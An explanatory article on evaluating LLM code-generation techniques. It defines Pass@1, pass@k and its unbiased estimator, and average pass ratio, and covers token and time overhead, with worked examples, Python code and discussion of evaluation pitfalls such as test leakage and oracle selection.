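# Measuring code-generation techniques on correctness and cost: Pass@1, average pass ratio, and time and token overhead

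## What is being compared, and the four measures

Code generation is the task of turning a description in ordinary language into a working program. The simplest way to do it with a large language model is to give the model the problem statement and keep the program it returns. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed many ways of getting better results from the same model, such as more elaborate prompts, loops in which the model corrects its own errors, and teams in which several instances of the model are assigned different jobs. A technique, or pipeline, is any procedure of this kind, from the problem statement to the one program it outputs at the end.

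Papers that propose a code-generation technique usually report four numbers for it. Pass@1 and the average pass ratio measure how correct the programs are. Token overhead and time overhead measure how many tokens and how much time it takes to generate them. The overheads matter because techniques differ greatly in how often they call the model.

### One problem, three techniques

Suppose the problem is to print the second-largest distinct value in a list of whole numbers, or NONE if there isn't one. The person who sets the problem also writes unit tests, each of which pairs a fixed input with the output that a correct program must produce. Public tests are available to the technique, which may run them while it works. Private tests stay hidden until the end and are used only to score the final program. The table lists two public and four private tests, with the output of three programs on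 each.

| Test | Kind | Correct output | Direct prompting | Self-repair | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | public | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 4, 1 | public | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 2 | private | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9, 9, 7, 7 | private | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | private | NONE | crash | crash | NONE |
| 5, 5 | private | NONE | 5 | crash | NONE |

Direct prompting, which papers call zero-shot, means asking the model once and taking its answer. Here the model sorts the list and picks the second item from the end, `sorted(numbers)[-2]`. This gives the wrong answer when the largest number appears more than once. Direct prompting does not run the public tests, so it does not catch the error. It makes one model call, and its program passes one of the four private tests.

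Self-repair starts from the same program but runs it on the public tests and asks the model to fix what fails. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) splits the process into generating code, executing it, explaining the failure and repairing the program. In the example, the first call produces the faulty program. The harness (the software around the model, which holds its instructions, tools and rules for managing context) runs the public tests and finds that 4, 4, 1 gives 4 instead of 1. A second call asks the model to explain why, and a third asks for a corrected program, which now removes duplicates first: `sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`. Both public tests pass and the loop stops after three calls, or two if the model writes the explanation and the fix in a single reply. The program still crashes on a list with only one distinct value, but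 the loop can't detect this because no public test covers that case.

A multi-agent pipeline divides the work among several roles, each a separate call or series of calls to a model. *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses an analyst, a coder and a tester. The analyst breaks the problem into steps, the coder writes the program from that plan, and the tester writes a report on it. The coder then revises the program and the tester reports again, until the tester finds nothing more to fix or they reach a preset limit. The tester reads the code and simulates the testing without running it, though other pipelines do run the program. For the list problem, the pipeline makes five calls: the analyst plans, the coder writes the duplicate-removing version, the tester points out the crash on short lists, the coder adds a check, and the tester approves.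 The final program passes all four private tests.

The outcomes are invented, and sampling the model again could reverse them. The call counts are more useful, especially at the upper limit. One problem can take 21 calls if the coder and tester may go ten rounds, or if a self-repair loop allows ten repairs, each preceded by a separate explanation.

### Tokens, and why calls are unequal

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *What is the difference between prompt tokens and completion tokens?* defines prompt tokens as those the user feeds into the model, and completion tokens as those the model generates in response. Many recent models also produce reasoning tokens before the visible answer. These do not appear in the answer text, but OpenAI counts them as output.

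Later calls tend to use more tokens than earlier ones because the harness has to send the context again. If the problem statement is 80 tokens long and a program is 60, direct prompting uses 140 tokens. In the repair loop, the second call sends the statement, the faulty program and a 30-token error message, and returns a 40-token explanation. The third call sends all of that and returns a fixed program. The three calls use 140, 210 and 270 tokens, or 620 in total, which is more than four times the tokens of direct prompting for three times the calls. The pipeline with an analyst, coder and tester makes five calls. With 150 tokens of role instructions in every prompt, and plans and reports of 40 to 90 tokens each, it uses about 1,900 tokens, roughly fourteen times as many as direct prompting.

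### The four measures

*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses all four measures and reports time and token overhead per problem.

- Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the single submitted program passes every private test.
- AvgPassRatio is the fraction of private tests that the submitted program passes on each problem, averaged over all problems.
- Token overhead is the number of prompt and completion tokens that a technique consumes, best stated per problem.
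- Time overhead is the wall-clock time from the problem statement to the final program, also best stated per problem.

The "1" in Pass@1 refers to the number of programs submitted for scoring. A technique may generate and discard other programs first, so a 21-call pipeline and a single prompt can both report a Pass@1. On the list problem, direct prompting and self-repair both fail on Pass@1, although their AvgPassRatio scores are 0.25 and 0.5. The multi-agent pipeline scores 1 on both measures.

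The two correctness measures go back at least to *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which calls them "strict accuracy" and "test case average". Papers differ in what they give a technique before scoring it. Olausson and colleagues gave their repair loop every test, without distinguishing public from private ones, so their pass rates measure something somewhat different from Pass@1 on hidden tests.

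### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with tests. Seven names recur in this literature.

- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.
- MBPP, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, introduced, covers programming fundamentals and the Python standard library; its manually verified version has 427 tasks with three tests each.
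- APPS has 10,000 problems from competition and practice sites, at introductory, interview and competition level, and evaluators often draw a sample of 300 from its 5,000 test problems.
- CodeContests, from *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), consists of contest problems split by date, so that all training data is older than the evaluation problems, of which there are 165 in the test set.
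- xCodeEval, from *xCodeEval* (2023), has about 7,500 contest problems in up to 11 programming languages.
- LiveCodeBench, from *LiveCodeBench* (2024), keeps adding recent contest problems, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answers in training.
- SWE-bench, from *SWE-bench* (2023), asks for a code change that resolves one of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

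Unlike the other benchmarks, SWE-bench requires the model to modify a large existing codebase instead of writing one self-contained program. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset that engineers had checked by hand, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

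### Why correctness alone misleads

*Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (Tian and Chen, 2026) shows how far correctness and cost can diverge. Tian and Chen proposed a technique called Specine and tested it against ten others, including direct prompting and MetaGPT, a well-known multi-agent pipeline.

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models its pipeline on a software company. A product manager turns the request into a requirements document, an architect writes a system design from it, a project manager assigns tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The engineer also runs and debugs the code, with up to three retries. Each role works from documents that other roles have written, so text accumulates quickly. In the configuration used in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*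 (2026), the product manager's output includes a competitive analysis, which may be reasonable for a new app but is excessive for a function that finds the second-largest number in a list.

The model in the two rows below is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in its version of July 2024.

| | Direct prompting | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 on APPS | 33.67% | 41.33% |
| AvgPassRatio on APPS | 43.61% | 49.90% |
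| Pass@1 on xCodeEval | 23.67% | 26.00% |
| Tokens, whole evaluation | 0.61 million | 27.20 million |
| Time, whole evaluation | 1.67 hours | 32.90 hours |

On the 300 APPS problems in the sample, direct prompting solved 101 and MetaGPT solved 124. MetaGPT is therefore better on Pass@1, but it used about 45 times as many tokens and took about 20 times as long, which Pass@1 does not measure.

Dividing the extra 26.59 million tokens by the extra 23 solved problems does not give the tokens used per additional solved problem, because the tokens are a single total for each technique while the 23 problems come from APPS alone. Tian and Chen do not state how many problems the total covers. Their five test sets add up to 1,230 problems, but two of the sets are extended versions of others, with the same problems and more tests, so only 765 are distinct. If the total covers 1,230 problems, direct prompting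 used about 500 tokens per problem and MetaGPT about 22,000. If it covers 765, they used about 800 and 36,000. MetaGPT used about 45 times as many tokens as direct prompting in either case.

MetaGPT had both a division of labour and a far larger token budget, so the two rows don't show which produced the gain. With 45 times the tokens, one could also have sent the original prompt dozens of times, run the resulting programs on some tests and submitted the best. Olausson and colleagues insist on this comparison for self-repair, which is worth doing only if it succeeds more often than fresh attempts using the same compute. Tian and Chen argue that the better results of agent-based techniques justify some extra overhead. That may be so, but without a baseline that uses as many tokens as MetaGPT, the figures don't show that the roles and documents contributed anything.

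Chance also affects the results. Tian and Chen ran every model at a temperature of 0.8, which leaves considerable randomness in the output, so either technique would probably solve a somewhat different set of problems on a second run. They repeated the Specine experiments three times and found little variation, but they report no repeats for direct prompting or MetaGPT.

MetaGPT's lead over direct prompting also depends on the tests. Tian and Chen scored the techniques on APPS-Eval, which adds more than 100 tests to each APPS problem. Direct prompting solved 40 of the 300 problems and MetaGPT solved 49, so the lead shrank from 23 problems to nine, although the two leads are almost the same in relative terms.

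GPT-4o-mini is an old model by now, and results on newer models do not settle whether teams of agents still help. Two 2026 papers compare direct prompting with the analyst, coder and tester pipeline of Dong and colleagues, both using GPT-5-mini on 300 APPS problems. (Neither includes MetaGPT.) Xu and colleagues found that the pipeline raised Pass@1 from 72.3% to 80.3%, but *Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (2026) reports a slight fall, from 79.33% to 78.00%, with ten times as many tokens. Xu and colleagues allowed at most three iterations and used the default temperature, while the other paper allowed up to ten and set the temperature to zero for code generation. The two samples of 300 may also differ. The direct-prompting scores alone are 21 problems apart, nearly as many as the 23 that separate MetaGPT from direct prompting on GPT-4o-mini.

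## Computing Pass@1 and pass@k

### One program, one verdict

As a formula, Pass@1 is the average of the verdicts v over the N problems, where a verdict is 1 if the submitted program passes every private test and 0 otherwise:

```
Pass@1 = (v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_N) / N
```

*SpecCoder* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) defines Pass@1 this way and generates one program per problem. A program that fails one of twenty tests gets a 0, the same as one that doesn't compile. Only the average pass ratio gives partial credit.

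### Several draws

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independently drawn programs passes every private test. If a single draw solves a given problem with probability p, all k draws fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The figure for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, credits pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which translated pseudocode into C++. *SPoC* used a slightly different measure. Its system tries up to B candidate programs on the public tests and submits one final program, which must also pass the hidden tests. With 100 tries, the success rate rose from about 25% to 44.7%. Since only one program reaches the hidden tests, this measure is closer to Pass@1 with a stated budget than to pass@k.

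The direct way to measure pass@k is to draw k programs per problem and check whether any passes. This estimate is right on average but noisy, because each problem contributes a single yes or no. The Codex paper instead draws a larger number n of programs per problem (200, for k up to 100) and counts the c programs that pass. Any k of the n programs could have been the k draws, so the estimate is the share of all groups of k programs that contain at least one correct program.

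Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k items from n. There are C(n, k) groups in total. A group has no correct program only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. For one problem, therefore:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 5. There are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only failing programs, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. When k is 1, each group is a single program, n − c of the n groups fail, and the formula reduces to c/n, the ordinary pass rate.

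The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true value on average over many repetitions of the experiment. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this by considering each group of k programs. The programs in a group are independent draws, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over all the groups keeps that expected value and uses all n programs.

The formula is awkward to compute as it stands. For n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits. Cancelling the common factors leaves a product of c small terms:

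```
C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n−c+1)) × (1 − k/(n−c+2)) × ... × (1 − k/n)
```

In the example this is (1 − 5/8) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.083, as before. In Python:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if k > n:
        raise ValueError("need at least k programs per problem")
    none_pass = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        none_pass *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - none_pass
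```

The check at the top matters when n is less than k. *HLS-Eval* (Abi-Karam and Hao, 2025), a benchmark for code that describes hardware, gives a version that returns 1 whenever fewer than k programs failed. That is correct as long as n is at least k, but with five programs and k = 10, it returns 1 even if none of the programs is correct.

An unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k programs per problem. The expected value of any estimate based on c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p when n is smaller than k. Estimating pass@100 from ten programs per problem therefore requires extrapolation, which is the subject of *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025).

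### Why the shortcut is too low

A common shortcut is to estimate p by c/n and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3 passes out of 10 and k = 5, this gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832, instead of 0.917. The true pass@5 is also 0.832 when p is 0.3, but this doesn't show that the shortcut is better, because a problem with p = 0.3 doesn't always produce three passes. The table lists the counts it can produce in ten draws and the estimate each method gives for them.

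| Passes out of 10 | Chance if p = 0.3 | Estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.1% | 0.500 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 0.917 | 0.832 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.996 | 0.969 |
| 6 or more | 4.7% | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.832 | 0.760 |

The estimator is too high for some counts and too low for others, but it averages out to the true value. The shortcut averages 0.760, which is seven points too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* explains that the shortcut amounts to drawing k programs from the pool with replacement, so the same failing program can be drawn twice instead of a new one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) attributes the bias to Jensen's inequality. Because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens out as p rises, errors in p that cancel on average do not cancel after the formula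 is applied. The same paper notes that estimating pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, as (c/n)^k gives a value that is too high on average.

The bias shrinks as n grows, so it distorts comparisons between scores computed with different n. On the same problem, the shortcut averages 0.818 with 50 draws, nearly six points higher than with 10, even though the model is the same.

A larger error is to put the Pass@1 of a whole benchmark into the formula. On HLS-Eval's code-generation task, DeepSeek V3 had a Pass@1 of 63.3%, from which the formula predicts a pass@5 of 99.3%, but the measured pass@5 was 65.9%. The model solved most problems either nearly every time or not at all, so four more samples rarely helped. The formula applies to individual problems, so it has to be computed for each one before averaging.

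Some evaluations combine k different agents and run each once. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging interfaces, estimates the chance that at least one agent succeeds by multiplying the agents' failure rates and subtracting the product from 1. This estimate is unbiased because each rate comes from separate runs, whereas the similar-looking but biased shortcut multiplies one noisy rate by itself.

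### Why the best temperature depends on k

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. According to the Codex paper, this is because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, and only one of them has to be correct for pass@k. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reports the same trend, although its solve rates changed little over a wide range of temperatures.

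Variety only partly explains why the best temperature changes with k. On any single problem, the temperature that gives the highest p also gives the highest 1 − (1 − p)^k for every k. The best temperature changes because a benchmark averages over different problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time at a low temperature and 60% at a high one, and solves a hard problem 0% of the time at the low temperature and 5% at the high one. Average pass@1 is 45% at the low temperature and 32.5% at the high one. Average pass@100 is 50% at the low temperature and 99.7% at the high one, because the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, while the hard one can be solved only at the high temperature.

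This depends on hard problems favouring higher temperatures, which they may not. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) proves sufficient conditions for the pattern but states that it is not universal. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that mixing temperatures across the k draws usually gives only a modest gain over a single temperature tuned to k.

A pipeline that drafts several programs and picks one may get a higher Pass@1 at a high temperature, while direct prompting, which has only one draft, may do better at a low one. Tian and Chen ran every technique at 0.8, which could put direct prompting at a disadvantage, but they report no other setting, so the size of any effect is unclear. Tuning the temperature separately for each technique, on problems outside the test set, would address this concern.

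### What the 1 counts

The 1 in Pass@1 is the number of programs submitted for scoring, regardless of how many drafts the model wrote first. Tian and Chen define k in Pass@k as the number of programs the model generates. Taken literally, that would make the score of a ten-iteration pipeline something like a pass@10. But their technique, Specine, ranks its drafts by the share of public tests they pass, breaks ties by the share of model-written tests they pass, and submits only the top draft. Specine doesn't use the private tests to choose that draft, so its score is a Pass@1.

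pass@k assumes an oracle. In the Codex paper's reading, it is the score one would get if someone who already knew the private tests picked the best of the k programs. The paper shows how much the oracle is worth on HumanEval, using Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions:

- A single program solved 37.7% of the problems.
- Drawing 100 programs and submitting the one to which the model assigned the highest average token probability solved 44.5%.
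- Drawing 100 programs and letting the private tests pick solved 77.5%.

The first two figures are both Pass@1, although the second required 100 times as many drafts. The 77.5% is a pass@100, which a user could not achieve without the private tests.

Selecting programs with public tests can achieve much of the oracle's gain. On the introductory problems in APPS, Codex solved 4.14% with one program and 25.02% when any of 1,000 programs could count. Scoring only the programs that passed the three example tests in the problem statement gave a "filtered pass@1" of 22.78%, close to the oracle's score without using the private tests to select programs. On the harder interview problems, the three figures were 0.14%, 3.70% and 2.64%, so the filter recovered less of the gain.

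AlphaCode's notation separates the number of programs drawn from the number submitted. 10@k is the share of problems solved when the system draws k programs and may submit ten of them, while pass@k allows it to submit all k. To choose the ten, AlphaCode discards programs that fail the example tests, runs the rest on inputs written by a model, groups programs that give the same outputs, and submits one from each group, starting with the largest. A large gap still remained between this method and perfect selection. In the same notation, the Pass@1 of a pipeline that drafts k programs is 1@k, which would tell readers how many programs the pipeline drafted.

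The same problem affects the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which lists simple agent loops next to systems that make several attempts and review them. All of them submit one patch per issue, so a difference between two entries may reflect how many attempts each system made.

The label stops being accurate once the private tests choose among the drafts or decide when to stop. Take the self-repair loop on the second-largest-number problem, whose final program still crashed on lists with only one distinct value. If the harness had also run the private tests before stopping, it would have found the crash and asked for another repair, and would have continued until the program was correct or the rounds ran out. The problem would then count as solved if any draft along the way was right, which is what pass@k measures. (The drafts are not independent, since each repair starts from the previous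 program, so the estimator above does not apply. Olausson and colleagues use a separate measure, pass@t, for repair.)

Very little feedback is enough to cause this. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of 56 tasks that ask an agent to build a backend service, tested a version in which the agent had a tool for running the final private tests during development. The tool returned only pass or fail and the broad phase in which a failure occurred, with no test names or error details. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two tasks (3.6%) without the tool. With it, the model solved the same two and five more (12.5%). The second figure is not comparable with another system's ordinary Pass@1.

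### Which tests a technique may see

Benchmarks such as CodeContests supply separate public and private tests, but APPS problem statements give their examples in prose, which a harness can't run. Tian and Chen therefore drew three of each problem's private tests at random, gave them to the techniques as public tests, and excluded them from scoring "to prevent result inflation".

It is worth working out what would happen if they had left the three tests in. No technique's Pass@1 would go up, because a program that passes all the tests also passes them with three taken away. What would change is the comparison. A technique that runs the three tests mostly submits programs that pass them, so its score would hardly move. Direct prompting never runs them, and would lose every problem on which its program fails one of the three but passes the rest. With GPT-4o-mini, direct prompting solved 101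 of the 300 problems and self-repair solved 110. If there were ten such problems for direct prompting and none for self-repair, self-repair's lead would grow from nine problems to nineteen, with exactly the same programs. (The average pass ratio would rise outright, since programs would earn credit for tests they had been fitted to.)

The removal leaves no tests for scoring a problem that had only three private tests. Python's `all()` returns True for an empty list, so a scorer that doesn't check for this case would mark every program for that problem as correct.

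Access to public tests is also an advantage. When Tian and Chen ran Specine without them, its Pass@1 on APPS with GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.33% to 51.00%, a difference of 16 problems. When a technique that runs public tests beats one that doesn't, some of the gain comes from the tests. A baseline of repeated direct prompting should therefore use the same public tests to choose among its programs.

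Some evaluations deliberately include the scoring tests in the prompt. The HLS-Eval prompt for code generation contains the test program later used to check the code, including the expected outputs. Abi-Karam and Hao consider this realistic, since hardware designers often have a test program before they write the design. Even so, the resulting scores measure performance on an easier task than writing a program for unseen tests.

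Passing visible tests is weaker evidence than it seems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on 449 repository tasks that checked models' first patches against model-written tests. The review reports that of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed those tests, 50 failed the withheld evaluation, as did 58 of 176 by the older GPT-4o. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) turns this into a measure, the test-feedback overfitting rate:

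```
programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones
-------------------------------------------------------------
           programs that pass the visible tests
```

The equivalent figure is 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches and 33% for GPT-4o's. The rate shows how often a technique stops too early, but it also depends on how strong the hidden tests are. Computing it takes no extra measurement if the harness already records both sets of results.

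*ExecCritic* (2026) is an example of careful separation in a technique that writes its own tests. One agent writes tests for a reported bug and another repairs the code. The test-writing agent never sees the correct fix. The harness uses the fix only afterwards, to check whether the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and the result never influences which tests or patches go forward. The repairing agent sees limited output from running the tests but not their source, which makes it harder to write code that merely satisfies them.

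### From model output to verdict

Several choices between the model's reply and the 0 or 1 can shift Pass@1 by as much as the technique under study.

Chat models often surround their code with explanations, so the scorer has to extract the program. HLS-Eval reports extraction as a separate stage, before compiling and testing. On the code-generation task, it could extract code in the expected format from 95.5% of the replies by Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, so 4.5% failed before any test ran. Many evaluations, including Tian and Chen's, use a sanitizer, a tool that removes text that isn't code. An evaluation should use the same sanitizer for every technique. A weak one mostly hurts direct prompting, because a pipeline that runs its own drafts has already had to extract the code.

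Length limits can also truncate programs. Tian and Chen allowed 1,024 tokens per reply, and a program cut off by such a limit will probably fail to compile. The limit needs particular care with reasoning models, because the reasoning may use all the tokens and leave an empty answer.

Time limits determine whether a slow but otherwise correct program counts as correct. The Codex paper stopped each program after three seconds. Under this limit, 3.70% of APPS interview problems had at least one passing program among 1,000. If programs that ran out of time but failed no test had counted as correct, the figure would have been 7.94%. An evaluator should state the limit and score all techniques on the same machine under a similar load, since a correct program can exceed the limit when the processor is busy.

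Crashes, compilation errors, timeouts and empty replies all count as failures, so the problem stays in the denominator. Suppose 15 of the 300 APPS problems had produced no usable output under direct prompting. Dropping them would raise direct prompting's Pass@1 from 33.67% to 35.4% with no additional correct programs. Dropping failed runs tends to inflate the scores of long pipelines most, because each additional call can also fail.

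It is fair to rerun a problem after an outage at the model provider, as long as the same rule applies to every technique and a failed private test never triggers a rerun. Retrying after an unreadable reply is also legitimate, but the retry is part of the technique, so its tokens and time count toward the overhead.

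## Computing the average pass ratio

Pass@1 gives no credit to a program that fails one private test out of twenty. The average pass ratio gives it 0.95.

### The formula

For a benchmark of N problems, the formula is:

```
AvgPassRatio = (t_1/T_1 + t_2/T_2 + ... + t_N/T_N) / N
```

T_i is the number of private tests for problem i, and t_i is the number that the program passes.

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* gives this formula for its test case average. Strict accuracy, its name for Pass@1, multiplies a problem's test results, so one failed test gives the problem a score of 0. The test case average takes the mean of those results instead. Hao, Li and colleagues (2022) called the measure AvgPassRatio in *AixBench*, a benchmark of Java methods. Tian and Chen use that name, as do Li and colleagues in the SpecCoder paper and Yin, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Improving LLM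 Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. All of them report it beside Pass@1. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) uses the same formula but calls it AvgTestPassRate.

Suppose a benchmark has three problems:

| Problem | Tests passed | Pass ratio | Verdict for Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 20 of 100 | 0.20 | 0 |

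Pass@1 is 1/3, or 33%. AvgPassRatio is (1.00 + 0.90 + 0.20) / 3, or 70%. In Python, with one list of True or False values per problem:

```python
def score(results):
    ratios = [sum(r) / len(r) for r in results]
    solved = [all(r) for r in results]
    return sum(solved) / len(solved), sum(ratios) / len(ratios)
```

A problem with no tests raises an error here instead of counting as solved.

A harness that reports only Pass@1 can stop at the first failed test, but AvgPassRatio needs the result of every test, which can be slow. With a three-second limit per test, a program stuck in an endless loop takes five minutes to fail the 100 tests of problem C. The total T_i must also include tests that never ran, such as those that a missing module kept from loading. In *CodeTeam* (2026), which generates whole repositories, attempts that passed every test the harness could collect still passed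 only 64% of the full suite on average.

The two measures are linked by a simple identity. Let F be the average pass ratio on the problems that the technique did not solve. Then:

```
AvgPassRatio = Pass@1 + (1 − Pass@1) × F
```

On the same programs and tests, AvgPassRatio can therefore never be lower than Pass@1. Readers can also use the identity to calculate F from published Pass@1 and AvgPassRatio scores. In Tian and Chen's APPS results for GPT-4o-mini, F is about 15.0% for direct prompting and 14.6% for MetaGPT. MetaGPT's six-point lead on AvgPassRatio came from solving more problems, and its failed programs were no closer to correct.

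### Why each problem counts once

The alternative is to pool the tests and divide the number passed across the whole benchmark by the total number of tests. In the example this gives 39/120, or 32.5%, less than half the per-problem average. Problem C has 100 of the 120 tests, so the pooled score mostly reflects the result on problem C.

The number of tests per problem depends largely on the problem's source. The APPS test set averages 21.2 tests per problem, but some problems have only two. Averaging per problem gives every problem the same weight, as Pass@1 does. The next table shows how pooling all the tests instead would affect the score for two changes to the example. One change fixes the last failing test on B, and the other raises C from 20 passed tests to 30.

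| | Pass@1 | AvgPassRatio | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programs | 33.3% | 70.0% | 32.5% |
| B now passes 10 of 10 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% |
| C now passes 30 of 100 | 33.3% | 73.3% | 40.8% |

Pooling gives the change to C ten times as much credit as the change to B, although B is now solved and C is still wrong. A technique could raise its pooled score by concentrating on the few problems with the most tests. AvgPassRatio gives the two changes equal credit, which is still generous to C because its solution remains wrong.

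The imbalance can be much larger in practice. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) has 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a program from its executable and documentation. Each task has between 224 and 14,645 tests, so the task with the most tests would make up 5.9% of a pooled score, compared with 0.5% if all tasks counted equally.

Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, measured the effect of weighting on 522 Python packages that a model had to reconstruct. Their technique scored 0.513 when every package counted equally and 0.464 when packages counted in proportion to their usable tests. The baseline scored 0.318 and 0.270, so the technique's lead was almost the same under both weightings, at 0.195 and 0.194. The lead stayed stable only because both techniques were scored with the same weights, so a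 pooled figure from one paper can't be compared with a per-problem figure from another.

### The case for partial credit

Hao and colleagues prefer AvgPassRatio because they want to measure how much the code helps a developer. They argue that a program that passes 90% of its tests is already useful, but it counts as a failure under pass@k.

This argument is plausible for a single program but less convincing as a defence of the average. A technique that passes 70% of the tests on each of ten problems has the same AvgPassRatio, 70%, as one that solves seven problems and fails every test on the other three. The first leaves a developer with ten programs to debug, while the second leaves three to write from scratch. Reporting the share of programs that pass at least 90% of their tests would address the argument more directly.

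Another argument for averaging is that strict accuracy can be too coarse to show progress. None of the four models tested in the 2021 APPS paper solved any of the 1,000 competition problems. Their test case averages on those problems ranged from 0.21% to 6.54%, which at least separated GPT-3, prompted with two examples, from the smaller models trained on the benchmark.

Partial credit is also supposed to reduce variance when a technique solves few problems. Li and colleagues trained SpecCoder, a small open model, to analyse the requirements before writing code, and they report 95% confidence intervals for both measures. On the 165 problems of CodeContests, the model had a Pass@1 of 0.030 ± 0.027 and an AvgPassRatio of 0.145 ± 0.037 before this training. The margin of error is 90% of the score for Pass@1 and about 26% for AvgPassRatio, so AvgPassRatio is much less noisy relative to its size,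 although its interval is wider in absolute terms.

The absolute margin matters more in a comparison because the difference between two techniques has to exceed it. SpecCoder led the untrained model by about six points on both measures, so AvgPassRatio did not separate them any more clearly than Pass@1. AvgPassRatio can separate techniques more clearly when one improves many programs without getting them to pass every test, but its variance is not always lower.

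### The case against it

The Codex paper reports only strict accuracy on APPS. It argues that the APPS paper included the test case average only to reduce variance, because so few programs passed every test. The APPS paper itself said that later research might use strict accuracy alone once models were capable enough. Models have arguably reached that point on APPS, since GPT-5-mini solves more than 70% of a 300-problem sample with direct prompting.

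There are also problems with the measure itself.

AvgPassRatio gives credit to programs that always print the same answer. Many contest problems have a yes-or-no answer. If 12 of a problem's 20 private tests expect YES, a program that ignores its input and prints YES scores 0.6. If a tenth of a benchmark's problems are like this and their tests are split evenly between YES and NO, constant programs raise AvgPassRatio by five percentage points without raising Pass@1.

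*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* guards against constant programs by including in its test set only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests that produce at least two different outputs. This stops a constant program from solving a problem, but not from earning partial credit on it. Pass@1 can also give credit to wrong programs when a problem has very few tests. The APPS paper reports a hand check of 12 problems with two tests each that one model had supposedly solved, and eight of the programs were wrong.

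Jin and colleagues correct for unearned credit by measuring a floor and a ceiling for each task. The floor is the number of tests that pass with an empty package, and the ceiling is the number that pass with the original code:

```
score = (tests passed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)
```

The score is limited to the range from 0 to 1. The floor was above zero for 87 of the 522 packages. For one, the data-validation package pandera, 1,577 of 1,807 tests passed with no code, so an empty submission would have had a raw pass ratio of 87%. Yang and colleagues discard any test that a dummy program passes. A floor also works for contest problems if the evaluator bases it on the best constant program. In the example with 12 YES answers, the constant program would then score 0 and a program that passes 16 of the 20 tests would score 0.5.

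**Results on tests of the same problem are correlated** because the tests all run the same program, so one bug usually causes many failures. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that incorrect model-written programs for CodeContests tend to fail broadly, not just on particular edge cases, and that any single test filters them out about as well as any other. This is consistent with the 15% average pass ratio of failed APPS programs.

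Correlation limits how much extra tests can reduce noise. If any two results on a problem have correlation ρ, the average of T results is as noisy as the average of this many independent ones:

```
T / (1 + (T − 1) × ρ)
```

With ρ = 0.5, 20 tests provide as much information as 1.9 independent tests, and 100 tests provide as much as 2.0. A confidence interval that treats the 120 tests in the earlier example as independent trials would be far too narrow, because those tests come from only three problems. Intervals for AvgPassRatio should be computed by resampling whole problems, as Li and colleagues did.

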